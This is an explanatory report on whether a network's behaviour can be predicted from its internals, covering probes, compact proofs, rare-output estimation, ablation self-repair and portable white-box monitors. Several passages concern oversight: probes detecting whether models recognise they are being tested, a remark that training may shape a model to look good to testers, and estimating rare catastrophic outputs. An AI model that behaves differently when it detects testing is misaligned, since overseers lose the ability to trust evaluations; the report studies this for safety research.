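*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that began in 2026 and sets a common test for such methods. It is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI models solve problems at the level of school mathematics olympiads. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

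One problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. Mathematicians have written the solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. They generate many variants and run the model on them. They call the model's original solution fragile if it fails on most variants, and robust otherwise. They leave out unclear cases, such as those where the model solves the original problem only some of the time.

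The plan is for at least eight models and 180 problems, with 150 problems for developing methods and 30 kept private for the final test. That gives about 1,200 cases for development and 240 for the test. Half the problems have never appeared on the internet, so the models can't have memorised them. Entrants may use the weights, the activations, the probabilities the model assigns to its words or any other statistic, and their score is the share of cases they classify correctly.

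The organisers had tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right in 58 per cent of cases, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning was right in 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The organisers report margins of error of 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe may be no better than guessing and the difference between the two methods may be due to chance. These figures are not evidence that activations add anything to the model's own uncertainty as a predictor.

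The final leaderboard is due on 1 December 2026. If an entry that uses activations clearly beats the best entry that uses only probabilities, that would be good evidence that activations add predictive value on hard problems. A small difference would mean little, because guessing could score from about 44 to 56 per cent even if all 240 cases were independent. The real range is probably wider, because the same 30 problems recur with every model.

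### Information that behaviour does not reveal

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't express when asked. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studied whether models distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The study covered 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

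Manek built a simple probe from 203 pairs of artificial prompts. In each layer, the difference between the average activations for "test" and "real use" defines a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction, averaged over the words. Manek calculated the scores for 200 test prompts and 200 prompts from real use, and measured by AUROC how well they separated the two groups. Then, in an ordinary prompt, Manek asked each model to classify the same 400 items with one word, "evaluation" or "deployment". Some of the results were:

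| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Model's own answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.507 |

The smallest Llama model had the strongest probe result of the 11 models, but its own answers were no more accurate than chance. Across all 11, the correlation between probe result and answer accuracy was about −0.09, so the probe result did not predict which models would answer well.

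The gap for the small Llama model is less striking than it looks. The model gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the items, and Manek calculated its accuracy from those. The probe's AUROC is somewhat too high because it comes from whichever layer best separated these same 400 prompts. AUROC also measures something different from accuracy. A model that answers "evaluation" every time has an accuracy of 50 per cent, even if it gives that word a higher probability for real tests than for other prompts. A fairer comparison would rank the prompts by the probability the model gives to "evaluation" and calculate an AUROC from that ranking. Manek also used only one wording of the question, and a different one might have produced better answers.

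Neither figure shows whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested, and Manek avoids claiming that the models use the information the probe recovers.

In 2025, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues used probes to measure how well the activations of 32 open-weight transformers represent sentence structure, and compared the results with the models' scores on targeted tests of English syntax. Such tests typically check whether a model gives a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to the same sentence with "is". The probe results did not predict the syntax scores. A model can choose the verb without using the structure that a probe detects, or by using structure in a form that the probe misses.

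A mismatch between a model's activations and its answers can sometimes be useful. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise wrong answers from the activations at the words containing the answer. They had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy improved most on questions where a model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was correct, even though the model rarely gave it. On the kind of question it was trained on, the probe also detected errors better than the model's output probabilities did, which is evidence that activations add predictive value.

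The advantage largely disappeared on other kinds of question. A probe trained on one dataset often did poorly on another, and where it seemed to carry over, the output probabilities were usually about as good. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have different internal signals of truth for questions that require different skills, rather than a single signal. A developer therefore needs to test such a probe on questions with known answers before using it on a new kind of question, and the test questions must be of that kind.

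## Can a network's performance be calculated from its parts without testing?

A network's weights determine its answer to every input, so in principle anyone who has them can work out its accuracy. The only exact method that works for every network is to run it on all possible inputs, which is a complete test. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter calculations. Some are proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy, and others are estimates that should be close but have no guarantee. The standard to beat is testing the network on a random sample of inputs, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

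### Proving a minimum accuracy

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

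Running the network on every possible list proves that accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues wanted proofs that need much less arithmetic, so they first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 100 million times as much as 35, but only 3.4 times as much as 49. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

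The first short proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list 20, 50, 35, 10, both the 20 and the 35 can pull the answer away from 50. Their joint pull is an average of their separate pulls, so it can't be worse than the worse of the two. If the network is right on all the simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 35, 50, 35, 10, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst about their order. The number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

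Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Since attention rises steadily with the size of the number, a proof can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the network faces the most harmful of them. The number of cases then grows with 64². The average results for the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
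| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers, with an averaging step | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The third takes 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points lower still. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof counts a list as wrong unless it can show that the network gets it right.

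The averaging step recovers some of this loss. Suppose the network's margin of safety is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. The first term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The second is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, but other factors can shift it by up to 1 in either direction. The sum is therefore never below 9. A proof that uses the minimum of each term separately gives a lower limit of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines the first term at y = 2 with the second at y = 1. If the second term's average for each y is first moved into the first term, the first term is always 10 and the remainder is at worst −1, which gives the correct limit of 9. This only helps if researchers know which variable a term mainly depends on, which they can learn by studying the mechanism.

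For a network this small, testing on a random sample would satisfy most users. If the network makes no mistakes on 64 random lists, they can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is above 95.3 per cent. The proof gives certainty rather than 95 per cent confidence, and it also tests the explanation of how the network works. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely usually had better guarantees.

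### Why small unexplained errors add up

The head's attention depends on a table with an entry for each pair of numbers. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, describes this table almost perfectly. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next pattern. A proof can therefore replace the table with this pattern and lose very little.

But calculating the full table takes a lot of computation because it is the product of four smaller tables of weights. One could shorten the proof further by simplifying each of the four before multiplying them, but each simplification leaves a small error. Gross and colleagues could put an upper limit on each error but couldn't explain how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee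 worthless.

The same thing happens with a simple sum. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, their total is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that uses only their individual sizes has to allow for a total of 100. Multiplying tables of numbers together makes the problem worse, since each later table can magnify the errors from earlier ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in a real network. If they are right, understanding the main mechanism better won't solve the problem, and proofs for deep networks will be either very long or very weak.

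Later proofs cover other mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five objects into one. The guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. Researchers have also written such proofs for a transformer that adds numbers as on a clock face. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proofs for larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. It suggests basing the proofs on crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but share features across several layers.

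### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with a typical case, which gives up the guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main research programme. It aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in any test.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how this could work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

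Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text of a specified kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once.

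One type of method, importance sampling, changes the inputs so that the rare output becomes common, then corrects for the change. If the output has a probability of one in a million and the new inputs make every case of it 10,000 times more likely, it will appear about 655 times in 65,536 runs. Each appearance counts as only 1/10,000, which gives

655 / (10,000 × 65,536) ≈ 0.000001.

Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose the new inputs. Gradients show how a small change in each input token would affect the model's score for the target token, and computing them requires white-box access.

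The other type works on activations. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's last step and split each set into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. They then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. From these, they calculated the share that would produce the target token. This method can detect an output that requires two unusual parts at once, even if the two never occurred together in the sample.

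Both types did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, which is not always feasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

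The comparison also made the methods look more practical than they were. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those true probabilities in practice. They also point out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but x determines x². In these models, treating the parts as independent tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare outputs.

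Their own method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, and shifts the copies slightly while keeping them typical of the model's activations. It then repeats these steps with a stricter threshold. If each of 20 stages keeps half the population, the estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

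When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this approach was more accurate than the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophe may therefore prefer the pairing method, even though it is more biased. Both studies used models with at most four layers and an output of a single token, whereas a harmful action by an AI agent may take thousands of tokens.

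### Calculating averages without running the network

In later work, ARC tries to avoid running the network at all. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. The task is to calculate the network's average output when every input number comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

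A single neuron shows the principle. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and turns negative sums into zero. The sum follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average after removing the negative values is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

This takes a few operations. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.3.

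For a deeper network, the method tracks the averages, variances and covariances of the activations from layer to layer. After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe the departure from it. Each additional order makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network but requires more computation.

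With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers (about 330,000 weights), the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory implies it would outperform sampling in a wider network. These comparisons are based on the number of operations, not running time, and in the current code a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

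The method did especially well on rare outputs. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs would take. For outputs that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, its typical error was under 30 per cent, while sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always have produced an estimate of zero.

### Trained networks are harder

This method suits random weights because the neurons' small deviations mostly behave as if they were unrelated. Training selects weights for how they work together, so treating the deviations as unrelated can be badly wrong for a trained network.

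ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten parameters and handles lists of two, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two output scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the region in which the inputs lie. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. From the weights, ARC could show that mistakes are possible only in two regions where a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost equal. The calculated share of such inputs is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. A sample would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

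ARC's calculations were about as efficient as sampling for a network with 32 parameters. ARC has not matched sampling for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Its researchers worked out what five of that network's 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a network by hand that scores 99 per cent. But they couldn't calculate the trained network's accuracy, because most of its other neurons are densely connected and the errors in the researchers' approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. So researchers can understand much of how a network works and still be unable to calculate how often it fails.

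ARC conjectures that every network's structure can be described briefly enough for a calculation using that description to do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". The description may still be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. ARC hopes to find it by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights.

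A researcher at ARC has since written that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. The calculations above also start from a known distribution of inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask a chatbot. The researcher would estimate it from samples of real questions, because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the questions that way.

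### Predicting the effect of removing many parts

A less ambitious calculation starts with measurements of a damaged network. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, propose a method called COAR, which predicts how ablating any set of components would change the network's output on a given input. It uses the weighted sum

output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

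where zᵢ is 1 if component i is working and 0 if it is ablated. Researchers ablate many different sets of components, record the outputs and fit the weights by regression. They can then predict the effect of sets they haven't tried.

Suppose a network's score for the correct answer is 10, and falls to 6 without component A and to 7 without component B. If the effects add up, the score without both is 3. But B may be a backup for A, so that the score stays at 10 as long as either one works and drops to 2 without both. The best-fitting sum for these four cases is then 4 + 4z₁ + 4z₂:

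| Working components | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 12 |
| Only A | 10 | 8 |
| Only B | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 |

The sum accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the scores but is wrong by 2 points in every case. It also predicts that losing A alone would lower the score by 4 points, when the score would not change. A sum can therefore fit the scores well overall and still miss that one part can take over for another.

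Shah and colleagues report that COAR worked across several architectures, datasets and tasks, and they used its weights to edit models' behaviour without further training. The weights can help a developer decide which parts to remove. But fitting them takes many runs of the damaged network, and the result applies to one input at a time, so COAR cannot replace testing the intact network on new inputs.

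### Loss as a sum over skills

Researchers can also divide a network's performance into skills without knowing which weights produce each one. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first. One piece might be the ability to continue a numbered list.

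In a simple version, the kth most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and lacking it adds a fixed amount of loss whenever it is needed. The extra loss of a network with the first n skills is then proportional to the total frequency of all the others, which gives roughly

L = L₀ + C/n^α.

L₀ is the loss of a network with every skill, and C is a constant. With α = 1, a network with the first 10 skills lacks a needed skill 5.8 per cent of the time, and a network with the first 100 lacks one 0.6 per cent of the time. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and the formula has the same form as the size term in the scaling laws for loss.

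If a network learns skills one after another, that could explain why its average loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Performance on a task that depends on the 500th skill doesn't improve until the network learns that skill, but learning it barely changes the average loss, which covers thousands of skills.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets built from separate skills. For language models, they used gradients to sort the models' predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the expected power law. The language model result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true list of skills in ordinary text.

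*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It also considers a version in which a network learns skills one after another, so the time needed to reach the nth skill is proportional to n. This version seems to agree better with published results in some cases. But if the kth skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k, both versions predict no improvement with size, contrary to what researchers observe.

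Even a correct account of this kind predicts only an average. To forecast a benchmark score, someone would also have to know which skills each question requires and in what order the network learns them.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

If a task requires several skills, a model's success rate on it may be the product of its success rates on each skill. Okawa and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They used artificial images to control which concepts the model saw together in training. For instance, a model might see large red, large blue and small red shapes, and then have to draw a small blue one.

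The models first memorised their training images and then learned to produce combinations increasingly unlike them. Progress on each separate ability multiplied the chance of success on a new combination, so the ability to combine them appeared suddenly. With four independent abilities that each succeed at the same rate, the product rule gives:

| Success rate of each ability | Success rate on the combination |
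|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

The separate scores may already show that performance on the combined task is about to improve, even while it is still very poor. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain sudden gains in modern generative models, but their evidence comes from a synthetic task.

These separate scores are external measurements, but they could help a developer forecast performance on a task that current models nearly always fail, if the developer knows which abilities the task requires. Okawa and colleagues knew the required abilities because they had designed the images. Nobody has a complete list of the abilities needed for a task such as fixing a bug in a large program.

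## Why do good component figures fail to predict the whole?

A tester can measure every part of a system accurately and still mispredict how the whole will perform. Parts often fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their success rates doesn't give the success rate of the system. A part's success rate also changes with the inputs it receives. More generally, a figure for one part describes how it performs under particular conditions, which the full system may not reproduce.

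### The same part in different surroundings

A processor cannot run without memory, an operating system and a program, so the industry's standard test, SPEC CPU2017, times a set of programs, called workloads, on a complete computer. Buyers treat the result as the processor's score. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that score is due to the processor.

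They collected scores for one Intel processor with different compilers (the software that turns a program into machine instructions), operating systems, memory sizes and disks. Depending on the workload, the score varied by between 12 and 437 per cent. They then compared this processor with one of a different design, made by another company, and divided the variation in the scores among its sources:

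| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Workload | 78.57% |
| Combination of processor and workload | 8.14% |
| Processor | 0.09% |
| Everything else | 13.19% |

The processor's share is too small to distinguish from the unexplained variation. This doesn't show that processors hardly matter, because the comparison included only two, and adding a much slower third would have raised the processor's share. The workload's share is large because some programs get higher scores than others on both machines, which doesn't help in choosing between the machines.

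The combination of processor and program matters most for prediction. Suppose processor 1 scores 10 on program X and 6 on program Y, while processor 2 scores 6 and 10. Both average 8, so the processor alone explains none of the variation, yet choosing processor 1 for program X raises the score from 6 to 10. No single figure per processor could show this. In the real data, the combination accounted for 86 times as much variation as the processor alone.

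Wang, Fan and colleagues propose to define a component's effect as an average over its surroundings:

E(c) = average over x of S(c, x),

where S(c, x) is the performance of the whole computer with component c, and x describes everything else, with each x weighted by how often it occurs in use. To compare two components, the tester runs both with the same x, so that whatever the surroundings contribute to both cancels out.

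The researchers mainly tested hyper-threading, which lets each processor core handle two streams of instructions (threads) at once. Under the standard SPEC method, performance fell by 10 per cent when hyper-threading was on. (This figure comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 0.06 per cent at one point.) However, the standard method also changed the number of threads, using 56 with hyper-threading on and 28 with it off. When the researchers ran each of 18,000 combinations of workload, input data, compiler setting and thread count with hyper-threading on and off, it gave an average gain of 1.8 per cent.

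Running every configuration is rarely practical. One paper reports that 110 randomly chosen configurations were enough for a confidence interval that contained the true average 99 per cent of the time. Such an interval can still be too wide to show whether a feature helps.

The 1.8 per cent average gain also combines losses and gains at different thread counts. Hyper-threading made the computer 6.5 to 13.5 per cent slower with up to 28 threads and 8.6 to 21.6 per cent faster with 29 to 56, and made little difference beyond that. The average applies to a user who chooses every thread count equally often, and someone whose programs never use more than 28 threads would do better with the feature off. The choice of workloads matters just as much. On ten small test programs, the processor was about 14 per cent slower with the feature on. It also beat the rival processor on those programs but lost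 to it on the SPEC workloads.

So the remedy gives a reliable answer for a stated mixture of conditions, but a different mixture can reverse that answer. For an AI system, x would include users' requests, the other modules and the available tools. Developers seldom know before release how these will be mixed.

### Parts that compensate for one another

Researchers who use ablation usually take the loss of performance as a measure of what the removed part did. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that this measure can be badly wrong. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways.

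A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the model's score for its preferred next word. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with the output it produces on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information they use.

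The later layers had changed their behaviour. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more than before, and some late perceptron layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer there adds 10 to the score, removing it therefore lowers the score by only about 3.

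In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. The compensation was partial and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation is a by-product of arithmetic. Before its last step, a transformer divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after, y is the score of the correct word, and d is the head's direct effect, then

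change in score ≈ (S/S′ − 1)y − (S/S′)d.

With y = 10, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2 per cent rescaling therefore offsets almost 40 per cent of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough.

Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of this compensation. The usual explanation is that backup parts switch on when the main part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts were already opposing the main signal. Suppose part P adds 1 to a score and part N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has switched on.

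To test this, they varied the strength of the main signal instead of deleting it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the right verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a later component r roughly follows a straight line:

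E(λ) = b + γλ.

A component is a counterweight if its slope, γ, is negative. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

If this holds generally, researchers could measure γ and correct their ablation results for it, but so far the main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line, and the line fails once the signal goes beyond full reversal.

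Whatever the mechanism, researchers can find compensating parts by removing several parts together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an old and well-understood language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for predicting the next word, "Mary". The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

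A search that ablates one head at a time will miss the eight, because they do little while the main three are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice:

growth = (effect of removing the head when the main heads are gone) − (effect when they are present).

Ranking the heads by growth identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best measure from the intact model. But the researcher has to know the main heads beforehand, and removing the wrong three heads did not reveal the backups.

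The importance of compensation depends on the question being asked. In the example with P and N, 0.3 is the right answer to how much the model would lose if P failed. Rushing and Nanda add that people tracing a circuit only need to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and that a reduced effect is often large enough for that.

Measuring the effect of removing one part isn't enough for someone who plans to remove many to make a model smaller. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, from a model with 410 million parameters. The rest of the model compensated more with each removal, partly because the heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost stopped suppressing copying. That source of compensation was nearly used up, so further removals could do far more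 damage than the first few suggested.

### More than one way to divide a network

Measuring parts also requires deciding what the parts are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network lead to a single answer. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation of a given kind.

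Conflicting explanations passed at every stage. Several sub-networks each reproduced the full network's answers perfectly, and the neurons in a single sub-network could be interpreted in several ways. Two algorithms scored perfectly on interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from the swapping test that Huang and colleagues used on Llama. A single algorithm could also be mapped to several places in the same network.

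The same activations can fit two readings of what a neuron computes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when exactly one is true and 2 when both are true. If a researcher counts 1 and above as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if only 2 counts as "true", it computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. For forecasting, this works with XOR, because it has only four possible inputs and any two explanations that fit all four must predict the same answers. With a language model, two circuits that fit all the tested inputs may still predict different answers to a new one.

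Individual neurons are often poor units to measure because one neuron can serve several features. Suppose two neurons store three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Ablating the first neuron erases the first feature and reduces the other two to 75 per cent of their strength. The result combines three effects, none of which is a property of the neuron alone. Measuring features instead of neurons avoids this problem, but Barez and colleagues point out that this measures features in isolation, while many behaviours come from several components interacting across layers.

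In 1962, Herbert Simon described when dividing a system into parts works. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms. Heat spreads quickly within each room and slowly between rooms, so an engineer studying one room can ignore the others over a short period and needs only their average temperatures over a longer one.

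For ablation, a similar condition is that the effects of removing two parts nearly add up. If e is the loss of performance, the interaction

I(A, B) = e(A and B) − e(A) − e(B)

should be small compared with e(A) and e(B). The speech translator comes fairly close to Simon's description, because its modules exchange nothing but text or sound. In a transformer, every block can read what all the earlier blocks have added to the residual stream.

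McGrath and colleagues found that the layers of their model were loosely coupled, in that ablating one attention layer changed only a few later ones. But those few layers made up for most of what the ablation removed. A part with few connections can still depend heavily on them, so counting connections is not enough to show that a network is nearly decomposable.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism. They would divide a behaviour into smaller functions, locate the parts that perform each one, and then put the system back together. If the reassembled parts don't reproduce the behaviour, the division has left something out.

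Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict. Knowing about these neurons lets researchers predict this kind of mistake, but not how often CLIP will make it in use. Kästner and Crook accept that this approach also takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made explanation method.

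### Comparing figures across models

Two networks can behave identically but have different internal figures, such as activations and weight sizes. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by a weight w, set negative results to zero, and pass the result on with a weight v. Doubling w and halving v doubles the neuron's activation but leaves the network's output the same for every input. If both weights start at 1, this also raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 4.25.

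Some figures only need to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average four bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.2 per token and its tokens average five bytes. Model B has the lower loss per byte, at 0.44 compared with 0.50 for model A.

Probes are harder to convert. A probe reads particular positions in a list of activations, and another model may have a list of a different length or use the positions differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

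1. Choose several hundred anchors, such as 300 quiz questions.
2. Run each model on the anchors, and join the activations from all its layers into one long list per anchor.
3. For a new input, calculate the angle between its list and each anchor's list. This gives 300 angles, whatever the size of the model.
4. Train a probe on the angles from one model, then apply it unchanged to the angles from another.

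The angle between lists u and v is arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)), which stays the same if the neurons are in a different order. The results were as follows, with each figure an average over several models:

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the same model | AUROC, carried over from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
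| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The maths probe kept 88 per cent of its advantage over guessing (0.280 of 0.318). Ordinary probes did no better than guessing when Bakker and Louizos moved them between two models whose activation lists had the same length.

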